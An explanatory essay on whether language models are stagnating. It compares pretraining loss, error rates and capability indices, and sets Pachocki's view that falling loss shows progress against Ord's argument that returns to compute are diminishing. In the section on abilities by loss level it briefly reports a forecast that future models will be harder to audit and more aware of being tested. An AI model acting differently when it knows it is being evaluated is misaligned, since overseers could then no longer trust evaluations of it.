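# Falling Error Rates and Persistent Failures: How to Tell Whether Language Models Are Stagnating

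## Loss, error rate and capability: what each one measures

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Its developers then train it further to answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks. Around 2020, researchers noticed that a model's prediction errors shrink in a regular way as developers use more computing power for training. Mistakes on tests have mostly fallen too, but people looking at the same results still disagree about whether the models are steadily improving or have begun to stall.

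Some of the disagreement over whether language models are stagnating comes from using different measures. Of two OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 predicts text better, but o3 does better across a broad set of tests, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). So whether models are still improving depends on which measure is used.

### Loss

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss is a penalty for giving low probability to the token that came next, usually calculated as the negative logarithm of that probability. For example, if the next token is "Paris" and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is −ln 0.5, about 0.69. If a later model gives it 0.6, the loss is −ln 0.6, about 0.51. A probability of 1 would give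 a loss of 0, and a probability of 0.01 would give a loss of about 4.6.

Researchers average this penalty over all the tokens of a text kept out of the training data. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) takes the average over stretches of 1,024 tokens. The resulting loss is also called "cross-entropy" or "log-perplexity". Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, and a loss of 0.51 is a perplexity of 1.67. At a perplexity of 2, the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

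The loss averages over very easy and very hard tokens. If a model assigns probability 0.9 to one correct token and 0.1 to the next, the losses are 0.11 and 2.30, and nearly all of the 1.20 average comes from the second token. A fall in average loss can therefore come from better predictions anywhere in the text, such as punctuation or the last line of a proof.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, published the company's loss figures, which it measures on its own internal code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and, according to 机器之心, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the logarithms are natural ones, the typical probability (the geometric mean) that these models gave to the right token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%. No one could guess from these percentages what the models can do. Yet by Pachocki's account, GPT-3.5 was notable for fluent conversation,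 and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

Two companies' raw loss figures can be compared only if both used the same test text and split it into tokens the same way. Developers differ on both, so the loss of 0.237 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 does not mean it predicts text three times as well as GPT-6.2 Astra. Splitting the same page into smaller tokens changes the average loss per token. Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text with the same tokens and got 0.819, which Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, lists alongside OpenAI's figure in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

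### Task error rate and capability

The task error rate is the share of test questions or tasks that a model gets wrong. A model that answers 88 of 100 questions correctly has an error rate of 12%. Researchers call a fixed set of such questions a benchmark.

Loss and error rate don't always fall together, because a test answer is either right or wrong, whereas a probability can change by any amount. Take a multiple-choice question on which a model picks the option it finds most likely. At first it gives the right option a probability of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.50, so it answers wrongly. After more training, the right option has 0.45 and the wrong one still has 0.50. The loss on that question has dropped by 0.41, but the answer is still wrong. A little more training raises the right option to 0.51, and the model now answers correctly, although the loss has dropped by only a further 0.13, less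 than a third as much as before. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024), a study of how loss on one text predicts loss on another, treats accuracy cautiously for this reason and cites work in which accuracy does not rise above chance until the loss falls to a certain level.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks on which an earlier team had tested models of many sizes. On 18 of them (39%), performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, it jumped suddenly, wandered, rose and then fell, got worse, or showed no trend. The text used to measure loss also mattered. The models were trained on either C4 or RedPajama, two collections of text. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, which collection looked better depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web text or program code.

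In one of their cases, results looked flat because the models' losses were too similar. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group of models showed no trend, but a second group, whose losses covered a wider range, showed one.

These were small research models, so the 39% may not carry over to today's commercial systems. Lourie and colleagues also report that models of different sizes tend to perform alike when their losses match. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that loss corresponds to capability as long as the pretraining data stay the same, even if the model's size, design or way of splitting text into tokens changes. Loss is therefore a fair guide to ability within one family of models trained on the same data, but a much weaker one across different data.

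A model's qualitative capability is the range of things it can do at all, and neither loss nor error rate measures it directly. GPT-2 could write a coherent paragraph, and GPT-3 gained a new kind of ability when it could pick up a task from a few examples in its instructions. When the error rate on a task falls from 100% to 60%, the model has begun to do something new, whereas a fall from 12% to 6% means it has become more reliable at something it could already do. An error rate also doesn't show what kinds of mistake a model makes. Of two models that each get 12% wrong, one may slip in arithmetic while the other confidently states invented facts. A recognisable kind of error that recurs, such as confidently inventing facts, is called a failure mode.

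Two broader measures are meant to capture ability across many tasks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines results on many benchmarks into a single scale, and Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. The time horizon, from the evaluation group METR, is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives GPT-4's time horizon as four minutes.

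### The scaling curve and its floor

A scaling curve plots loss or error rate against what developers put in: compute (the amount of calculation), data or model size. For loss against compute, the standard form is

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

Here C is the compute used for training, usually a count of arithmetic operations, and L(C) is the resulting loss. L∞ is the loss floor, the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor. The positive constant A sets the height of the curve and depends on the text and the training method. The small positive exponent α sets how fast the loss falls as compute increases. The term A·C^(−α) is the reducible loss, which more compute can reduce.

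Loss has a floor because text is partly unpredictable. For example, a bent coin might land heads nine times in ten. The best possible predictor gives heads a probability of 0.9 every time and has an average loss of 0.325 per toss, which no amount of training can reduce. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.362, so its reducible loss is 0.037.

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) also treats a language model's loss floor as a property of the text, not the model. The floor still depends on how much text the model can see, since more preceding words can only make the next one easier to predict. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, traces the floor to information missing from the input, such as a reader's taste or an unstated requirement.

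Majumdar's treatment of program code helps explain why loss and error rate can have different lower limits. Many different programs satisfy the same specification, with other variable names or another layout, and no model can know which one a given programmer typed. The loss on code therefore has a lower limit above zero, but a model could still write a program that passes the tests every time.

The curve's shape is easiest to see with invented numbers. Let the floor be 0.5 and the reducible loss 0.4, and let each tenfold increase in compute halve the reducible part (which makes α about 0.3). The total loss then goes 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.55. On a chart of total loss this looks like a process running out of steam, although the reducible part halves every time. Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms gives

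ln(L − L∞) = ln A − α·ln C

which is a straight line with slope −α. That is why researchers draw these curves on logarithmic axes, and why a bend in the total loss does not by itself show that anything has changed.

The line is straight only if the value used for the floor is right. Suppose an analyst puts the floor of the series above at 0.45 instead of 0.5. The reducible loss then appears to be 0.45, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, and each tenfold increase in compute appears to cut it by a smaller fraction than the one before. With a floor of 0.54, the same data give 0.36, 0.16, 0.06 and 0.01, and progress appears to speed up.

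Nobody has a good estimate of the loss floor for language. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a curve with no floor and an exponent of about 0.05, so that ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%. They saw no departure from this curve at the largest scales they reached, though they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) estimated floors for images, video and generated mathematics problems, where the exponents for compute lay between 0.1 and 0.19, but they could get no meaningful estimate for natural language. Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the weaknesses of loss as a yardstick in 2026.

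The formula also holds only for one training recipe. Better training methods lower the curve, so the loss can drop without more compute. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that such improvements have driven so much of the recent gain that the compute used in a single training run is a poor guide to a model's ability, 机器之心 reports. A chart of loss against compute can therefore look quite different from a chart of loss against release date.

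### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss. This produces a base model. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a checker rewards good answers or completed work, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the rewarded behavior more likely.

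The two companies describe training after pretraining differently. Pachocki writes that it elicits abilities the model already gained in pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that RL teaches models to solve science problems and write code. On Pachocki's description, loss measures the abilities that later training draws on. Kaplan's description leaves more room for abilities that loss does not measure.

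RL cannot lower pretraining loss because the published figures describe the base model, before RL begins. Loss also doesn't capture the benefit of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which models trained with RL write out intermediate steps before they answer. Asked for 17 × 24, such a model can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add the two to get 408. But when loss is measured on the text "17 × 24 = 408", the model must predict "408" without writing those steps first. Pachocki grants that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically raises capability but leaves perplexity unchanged.

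In Anthropic's figures, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all have a pretraining loss of 0.279, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. Epoch AI finds a similar effect across the industry. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

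### Three things that people call a plateau

Stagnation, or a plateau, is a lasting halt or sharp slowdown in capability gains while effort keeps growing. The condition about effort matters because an unchanged loss across several products may only mean that a developer built them all on one base model and spent its effort on RL. People use "plateau" for three different observations.

Some people who say language models are stagnating mean that loss has stopped falling. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models came close to that from 2022 to early 2026, falling by only about 0.022 a year, and then fell by about 0.156 a year.

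Others use "stagnation" to mean that ability has stopped growing, but ability, as measured by the ECI, grew fast through much of the period when loss was falling slowly. Conversely, METR found no comparable acceleration in the ECI when the loss of OpenAI's models began to drop faster in 2026, according to 机器之心. Henighan and colleagues saw a milder mismatch in 2020. They trained models to generate images, then trained them further to classify images, and classification errors kept falling with model size even after the loss on generating images had nearly levelled off.

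A plateau can also mean that the same failures remain. Suppose one model invents a source in 10% of its answers and its successor does so in 2%. The successor's error rate is five times lower, but it still invents sources. If users also give the successor longer and harder work, they may encounter invented sources about as often as before. Loss and ability can both improve while this kind of plateau persists.

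Researchers interpret the evidence in four ways. Pachocki and others take the continued fall in loss as a sign of continued progress, since new abilities have kept appearing as it falls. A second group accepts that loss is falling but argues that each further gain takes so many more resources than the last that returns to scale are diminishing. Critics who look past the averages see a plateau in the failures that recur in model after model. Others argue that no existing measure, whether loss, error rate or index, has units that could show a plateau or rule one out.

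## The view that falling loss shows continued progress

Jakub Pachocki makes the fullest case for judging progress by loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay that OpenAI published in November 2026 along with its loss figures. He wrote it to propose shared limits on AI development. The proposal rests on the claim that how well a model predicts text is a lasting guide to its general ability, while tests of particular skills soon go out of date.

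### From prediction to general ability

Pachocki argues that most of the techniques behind an AI product's skills draw on a single source, though the product can look like ordinary software with a different technique for each skill. In this simplified account, a company builds a large computer, uses it to train a compressor on a huge body of text, and then applies prompting (written instructions), fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) or RL to bring out abilities the compressor already has.

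A predictor can be used to compress text because better predictions let the text be stored in fewer bits. A coding scheme can store a token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of 0.5 takes up one bit, and one with a probability of 0.125 takes up three. If OpenAI's loss figures use natural logarithms, dividing them by 0.693 converts them into bits. GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 then becomes 1.43 bits per token, and a later model's loss of 0.76 becomes 1.10. A million tokens of OpenAI's code would shrink to about 179 kilobytes with GPT-3.5 and about 137 with the later model.

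Compression can lead to ability because some tokens are hard to guess without understanding the text. In a program, a variable's name is easy to predict after its first use, but a line that fixes a bug is much harder to predict because it depends on what the program is meant to do. A model that has learned to work this out will give the correct line a higher probability, which lowers its loss.

Pachocki uses GPT-4 to show how pretraining and later training fit together. GPT-4 could already make good use of chain-of-thought reasoning, so OpenAI worked to strengthen that ability, which led to today's reasoning models. Those models improved a great deal while loss hardly moved. This is consistent with Pachocki's account, because the later work strengthened an ability GPT-4 already had.

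The idea grew out of the scaling curves that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published in 2020. A developer could train a few small models, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. The curve did not predict what the larger model would be able to do, but developers expected lower loss to bring broader abilities.

For several years the expectation held up well. Each major model trained on vastly more data than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and the gains were so regular that people called them laws. Caputo (2025) writes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China were drafting or revising AI rules that largely took the same expectation for granted, even as evidence grew that pretraining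 might be "hitting a wall".

Headlines in autumn 2024 were already saying that scaling was over. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model, in February 2025, and it disappointed many people. GPT-5 then used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported by Transformer. But loss fell steeply at OpenAI in 2026, so it had not stopped falling for good. Pachocki credits most of that acceleration to long-running investments in research and computing power, and a smaller part to automation. The episode is good evidence that two or three flat years are not enough to conclude that pretraining gains have ended, but it doesn't show whether ability improves as loss falls.

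### Why loss may outlast benchmarks

A benchmark is useful only while some models fail parts of it. Pachocki points out that it would make little sense to give GPT-2 or GPT-3 most of today's tests, and that the tests of their time were largely saturated by GPT-4, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to separate models. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* observes that no one has built a single test with questions easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

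METR's time horizon gets around this by combining three sets of tasks and ranking every task by how long it takes a human expert. One set has 66 small programming steps that take 1 to 30 seconds each, and another has problems that might take an expert eight hours. Even so, METR ran short of hard tasks. Lee reports that when METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it estimated a time horizon of 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours, and the model had solved some of the hardest problems available.

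Measuring loss doesn't require a supply of harder questions. OpenAI measures it on a fixed snapshot of company code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Every token works as a graded question, and weak and strong models both get meaningful scores on the same text. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, agrees that loss has held up remarkably well as a measure while many benchmarks became obsolete.

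Measuring loss on a fixed text also has limits. OpenAI's published series uses code and starts with GPT-3.5, so it can't compare GPT-2 with today's models. It leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because, given their training data, their skill at predicting code is a poor guide to their general ability. Pachocki thinks general text would suit a comparison that includes them, but chose code because OpenAI relies on those numbers most today. The series is also most informative about how well models handle code, and a company that trained on more code could lower this loss without improving its model at, say, history.

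### Abilities by loss level

Pachocki links several loss levels to new abilities. GPT-3.5, at a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation and became the basis of the first ChatGPT. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason productively in steps. Models below 0.8 had what Pachocki calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics.

Pachocki gives the most detail about mathematics. OpenAI had tested its models on unsolved problems for more than a year. When it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it began to get groundbreaking results. Staff who had once worked in mathematics or related fields saw answers to questions they had long thought about appear one after another in a single chat thread.

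No one predicted any of this in advance. Pachocki stresses that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these levels. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, makes the same point in a remark that thezvi quotes: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". A company could forecast the loss of its next model fairly well, but it learned what the model could do only by trying it. (Some researchers dispute whether abilities really appear suddenly or only look sudden because of how tests score them.)

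These surprises lead Pachocki to expect more. He writes that further transformative abilities should come when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them yet. He also expects models at that level to be harder to audit and more aware of when someone is testing them.

That level may be close. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI already had an unreleased model at 0.732 in November 2026. If loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, the 2026 rate that Cotra and Denain calculated, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after that model and 0.68 after about four months.

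Loss could also fall faster if models help to improve their successors. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, writes in a summary that thezvi reproduces that clever ideas lower the loss, a lower loss means a better model, and better models are better at having clever ideas. Pachocki writes that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. He thinks pretraining research could produce a burst of discoveries like the one in mathematics as soon as 2027.

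### Why a small gain might matter more near the floor

Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only by about 0.03 between GPT-6.2 Astra and the unreleased model of November 2026. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly as it nears its floor, but he also expects each small drop to bring a larger gain in intelligence, so he doesn't see the smaller drop as a sign of diminishing returns.

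The reducible loss is the part above the floor. If the floor is 0.60, a model at 0.76 has 0.16 left to remove, and a fall to 0.73 removes 19% of it. If the floor is 0.70, only 0.06 is left, and the same fall removes 50%. The table compares this step with the earlier one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 for several possible floors.

| Assumed floor | Reducible loss removed by a fall from 0.99 to 0.91 | Reducible loss removed by a fall from 0.76 to 0.73 |
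|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 4% |
| 0.50 | 16% | 12% |
| 0.60 | 21% | 19% |
| 0.65 | 24% | 27% |
| 0.70 | 28% | 50% |

The recent step looks smaller, but it removes the larger share of the loss above the floor only if the floor is higher than about 0.62. Pachocki forecasts that models will reach 0.68, and no model can get below the floor, so the floor can't be higher than 0.68 if the forecast is right. No one knows whether the floor is between about 0.62 and 0.68.

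Even then, removing a larger share of the reducible loss need not mean a larger gain in ability. It would if the last tokens a model learns to predict were the ones that demand the most understanding. Suppose one token in every 100 depends on following a long argument, and a new model raises its probability for those tokens from 0.1 to 0.5. The average loss falls by only 0.016, although the model has learned something important. But the average loss would fall just as much if the new model instead raised its probability for every token by 1.6%, say from 0.500 to 0.508, which no user would notice.

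Pachocki's claim about the floor also makes it hard for a slowdown in loss to count against his view. On that view, a fast fall in loss means that models are improving quickly, but a slow fall may mean that they are nearing the floor, where the same drop in loss reflects a larger gain in ability. Only a separate measure of ability could distinguish a model that is improving quickly near the floor from one that has stalled.

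### Four weaknesses that Pachocki admits

The unknown floor is one of four weaknesses that Pachocki lists. Another is that different companies' figures are hard to compare, partly because the companies train on different mixtures of data. Mustafa Suleyman, head of AI at Microsoft, suggests that companies report bits per byte of text instead of loss per token, as thezvi notes. Suppose one model splits a 500-byte page into 100 tokens and has an average loss of 1.0, while another splits it into 200 tokens and has an average loss of 0.55. The second model's loss per token is little more than half the first's, but its total loss on the page is 110, against 100 for the first, so it predicts the page slightly worse. Dividing each total by the number of bytes ranks the two models correctly.

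Companies would still need a common text, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a reasonable third party could make fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

Pachocki also concedes that loss doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. Researchers at Google DeepMind add that a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A model lowers its loss by predicting what people write, which is often false. If most web pages that mention a popular myth go on to repeat it, a better predictor will give the myth a higher probability. Falling loss therefore doesn't show that a model has stopped making false statements.

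The remaining weakness is that loss does not reflect advances made outside pretraining, especially chain-of-thought reasoning. The effect of these advances can be large. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that companies could already turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher through post-training alone.

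Larsen and colleagues are not very worried about the unknown floor or the lack of a link to real tasks, because they want AI development to slow down now, whatever the exact figures. Those two problems matter more to someone who wants to know whether models are still improving.

### How well the evidence supports the inference

Pachocki matched abilities to loss levels after OpenAI had seen the abilities. Every model has some loss, so any new ability can be matched to the loss of the model that first shows it. For that loss to be a real threshold, other models that reach it should also gain the ability, and models with higher loss should not have it.

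Microsoft measured the loss of MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test text, and the result puts the model, in Suleyman's words, "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. If loss is as good a guide to ability as Pachocki believes, the two models should be about equally able after similar later training. Comparing them would be one way to test his view. Pachocki's essay, which appeared before Microsoft's figure, makes no such comparison.

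There is also little data. Cotra and Denain count 13 models in OpenAI's series, and Pachocki links abilities to only four points on the scale: 0.99, 0.91, below 0.8 and 0.76, the last two of which overlap. Loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so that period adds almost nothing to the list. Some people also doubt the shape of the curve, including the philosopher Toby Ord, who is concerned that it may come from the way OpenAI took the measurements.

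Zvi Mowshowitz raises a more basic problem on thezvi. He doesn't doubt Pachocki's story about mathematics, but he asks how much of the link between loss and ability is mere correlation, since everything about these models improves over time. The abilities Pachocki lists appear in the same order whether sorted by release date or by loss: fluent conversation in 2022, chain-of-thought reasoning in 2023 and research mathematics in 2026. Any quantity that rose or fell steadily over those years would give the same order, so the order can't show that lower loss produced the abilities.

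A better test would compare results before and after a change in loss alone. In Pachocki's account, the switch to the 0.76 model comes closest, because OpenAI had been posing open problems for over a year and the results changed when the model did. But the new model may also have differed in its later training. OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving an older and a newer base model the same RL and the same amount of time on the same problems.

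The faster fall in loss in 2026 is another such moment, and it counts somewhat against Pachocki's view, since broad capability indices did not speed up with it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation from METR researchers. Models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and improving at this can raise test scores while loss barely moves. Under this hypothesis, OpenAI's earlier models gained more from using long outputs and its recent ones gain more from better prediction, so the indices could rise steadily throughout.

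Some evidence for Pachocki's view doesn't depend on his list. *Small-Scale Experiments* found that loss corresponds to ability when the pretraining data stay the same. According to 机器之心, OpenAI has also found that the range of tasks its models can do without writing out their reasoning grows as loss falls, and Kaplan accepts this finding. Removing the written reasoning takes away much of what RL adds, so this finding links loss to ability more directly than a comparison of finished products does. Kaplan opposes relying on loss alone to set limits, but he calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

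This evidence is a good reason to treat a fall in loss as a sign of a better base model, at least when one company measures similar models on the same text. A high loss is weaker evidence that a model is incapable. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives zero probability to every token containing that letter, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could still do almost any job.

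The evidence for particular thresholds is much weaker. The predicted jump at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 is not yet a strict test, because almost any impressive result could be called a transformative ability. OpenAI could make it stricter by publishing a list of problems that its 0.73 model fails and the number it expects a 0.70 model to solve. It could then give both models the same later training and count how many of the problems each one solves.

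## The view that the returns to scale are running down

Pachocki judges progress by how far loss has fallen, while the philosopher Toby Ord looks at the resources each fall requires. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Ord accepts that AI has improved very quickly over time but argues that it has improved slowly for the resources it consumes. Each further gain of the same size takes many times the compute of the last one. Developers cite the smooth scaling curves as a reason for confidence, but Ord reads them as evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

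### What it costs to halve the loss

Ord starts from the 2020 curves that convinced Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, that scale was the way forward. Kaplan and colleagues found that, with enough data and a well-chosen model size, loss follows

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050

where C is compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on the vocabulary and on how the developer splits text into tokens. The formula has no floor. If loss halves when compute rises from C₁ to C₂, then

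(C₂/C₁)^(−0.050) = 1/2

C₂/C₁ = 2^(1/0.050) = 2^20 = 1,048,576

Each doubling of compute lowers loss by about 3.4%, and it takes 20 doublings to bring it down by half. Ord finds the same thing on the original chart, where loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises a millionfold. Smaller cuts cost less, but the price climbs quickly:

| Cut in loss | Compute needed under the 2020 formula |
|---|---|
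| 10% | 8 times as much |
| 20% | 87 times |
| 30% | about 1,250 times |
| 50% | about 1 million times |
| 75% | about 1 trillion times |

Ord also inverts the formula to show that, if "accuracy" means one divided by the loss, compute has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy, data as the 11th power and model size as the 13th. Problems that computer scientists regard as tractable rarely involve powers above 3.

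The figure of a million is rough, because small changes in the exponent change it a lot. An exponent of 0.06 would make it about 100,000, and 0.04 would make it 33 million. Kaplan and colleagues' formula held over a 100-million-fold range of compute, which is only enough to halve the loss about one and a third times. The trillionfold figure in the table is therefore an extrapolation well beyond the data.

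In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord says that halving the remaining "error", by which he means loss, takes a million times as much compute. If loss halves from 1.0 to 0.5, the typical probability a model gives the right token rises from 37% to 61%. The same change in loss could cut the share of test questions the model gets wrong to almost nothing or leave it almost unchanged.

Compute rose about 70-fold at each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4, from 4×10^21 operations to 3×10^23 and then 2×10^25. Under the 2020 formula, 70 times the compute lowers loss by only 19%. Yet Ord told 80,000 Hours that GPT-3 felt "worlds away" from GPT-2, and GPT-4 felt like another real improvement. He agrees that ability, as users experienced it, scaled much better than loss did. His complaint is about efficiency. People should expect to notice a difference when compute rises 70-fold, just as they would between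 a £1 bottle of wine and a £70 one.

### Steady gains on a logarithmic axis

When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's score on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students. One plots the score against the compute OpenAI used for RL, and the other against inference compute, which a model uses each time it answers. The points in both charts lie close to a straight rising line, so progress looks steady.

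The horizontal axis is logarithmic, however, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. On the inference chart, about 100 times more compute raises the score from roughly 20% to 80%, or 30 points for every tenfold increase. If the 20% score costs $1 a question, 50% costs $10 and 80% costs $100, so the first 30 points cost an extra $9 and the next 30 cost an extra $90. On an ordinary axis 10 centimetres wide, half of the curve's rise would occur in the first centimetre.

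Ord's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) contrasts this with the familiar chart of Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. That chart has a logarithmic vertical axis, which turns exponential progress into a straight line and makes it look less dramatic than it was. A logarithmic horizontal axis makes exponential growth in costs look less dramatic in the same way. Ord finds the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose scores on hard competition mathematics rise in a straight line only when the number of tokens it writes is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

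A chart of this kind can still fairly describe progress over time, as long as developers keep multiplying their compute. If compute quadruples every year, it grows tenfold in about 20 months, and a straight line on the chart means a steady gain per month. When compute budgets stop multiplying, the line can no longer be used to predict future progress.

A straight line also doesn't show that a model has become better at reasoning. Ord compares o1 with *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), in which Brown and colleagues ran a model up to thousands of times on the same problem and kept the best solution. This brute-force method also gives nearly straight lines between about 20% and 80%. Repetition alone can raise a score, since a model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has an 18% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 100. Ord guesses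 that o1 does better than brute force, but the published chart offers little evidence either way.

The results for OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, raised the same problem. On ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy, versions of o1 had scored between about 8% and 32%. A preview of o3 scored 76% in one run and 88% in a more expensive one. The first run used more than 10 times the compute of the cheapest comparable o1 run, and the second more than 1,000 times. The second run cost about $3,000 a puzzle, against about $3 for an untrained person. In that run, the model made 1,024 separate attempts at each puzzle, each about as long as a 50-page paper, and submitted the most common answer. OpenAI had also tuned the preview on similar puzzles, and the version it later released scored about 50%, Ord told 80,000 Hours.

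No one had run o1 and o3 at the same cost, so the chart could not show how much of the gain came from a better model. Lines drawn through each model's points suggest that o3 was somewhat better for the money, though Ord calls this weak evidence. He would be more impressed by a model whose scores level off higher or whose line is steeper. METR published such a chart for machine-learning research tasks, on which people gain more from extra time than language models do.

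### Reinforcement learning and inference compute

Ord's estimate of the returns to RL comes from the same pair of o1 charts. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, sets out the calculation. Raising the AIME score from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much inference compute, whereas multiplying RL compute by 100 raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line therefore has roughly half the slope of the inference line on a logarithmic axis, so going from 20% to 80% through RL takes four tenfold increases in compute instead of two, or 10,000 times as much.

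The estimate depends heavily on rounding. A rise from 33% to 66% over two tenfold increases in compute is 16.5 points per increase, slightly more than half of 30. At that rate, a 60-point rise takes 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,300 times the compute. OpenAI also removed the numbers from the horizontal axis, so readers have to infer that each chart spans about a hundredfold range. Ord checked the estimate against o3's training curve and later comparisons between o1, o3 and GPT-5, and they were broadly consistent with it.

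The kind of compute matters as well as the amount. A company pays for RL once and can spread the cost over every later use of the model, but it pays for inference each time someone asks a question. Much of the benefit of RL comes from teaching a model to make good use of longer outputs, which users then have to pay for. Ord gives the example of a model that might have cost $1 an hour to run. If a developer instead gets the same ability by using 10,000 times more inference compute, the model costs $10,000 an hour, and few employers would want it.

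Epoch AI agrees that inference is often the more efficient use of compute on a task that a model can already solve with enough of it. But it doubts the figure of 10,000, because better algorithms can change the slope of an RL curve. In one study, Scaled RL had more than twice the slope of GRPO, an older method, on similar tests. If o1's RL line had been twice as steep, RL would have matched inference, and 100 times the compute would have been enough. The study used much less compute than o1 or o3 did, so it doesn't show that OpenAI could have managed the same, but it does show that a slope measured on one early model is a poor basis for a general law.

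OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently in 2024, since RL was still a small part of training costs. Epoch AI thinks better and more varied training tasks have probably improved the returns since then.

### An older projection for program code

Before reasoning models arrived, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, projected how much better models would get at writing programs from extra spending on compute alone. It expected the share of generated programs that passed their tests to rise from about 65% at $10 million to 75% at $100 million, but to reach only about 80% at $1 billion and 90% at $1 trillion.

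According to CSET's own summary, record pass rates were already higher than these, because people had found cleverer ways to use existing models. The projection varied only the budget, so it was a fair estimate of the gains from spending alone but a poor forecast of the results programmers would get.

The same numbers show that the cost of lowering loss does not carry over to wrong answers. In CSET's projection, failures fall from 35% to 10% while spending rises 100,000-fold. If failures follow a power law in spending, the exponent is about 0.11, and halving the failure rate takes about 600 times the money, far less than the million-fold increase needed to halve loss.

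### The floor under the loss

One objection to Ord's calculation is that total loss includes a floor that no amount of compute can remove. OpenAI's code loss was about 0.76 for the model that began producing research mathematics. If the floor is higher than half of that, 0.38, halving the loss is impossible, and the failure to do so would not show whether models were improving. A better measure is how much compute it takes to halve the reducible loss, which is the part above the floor.

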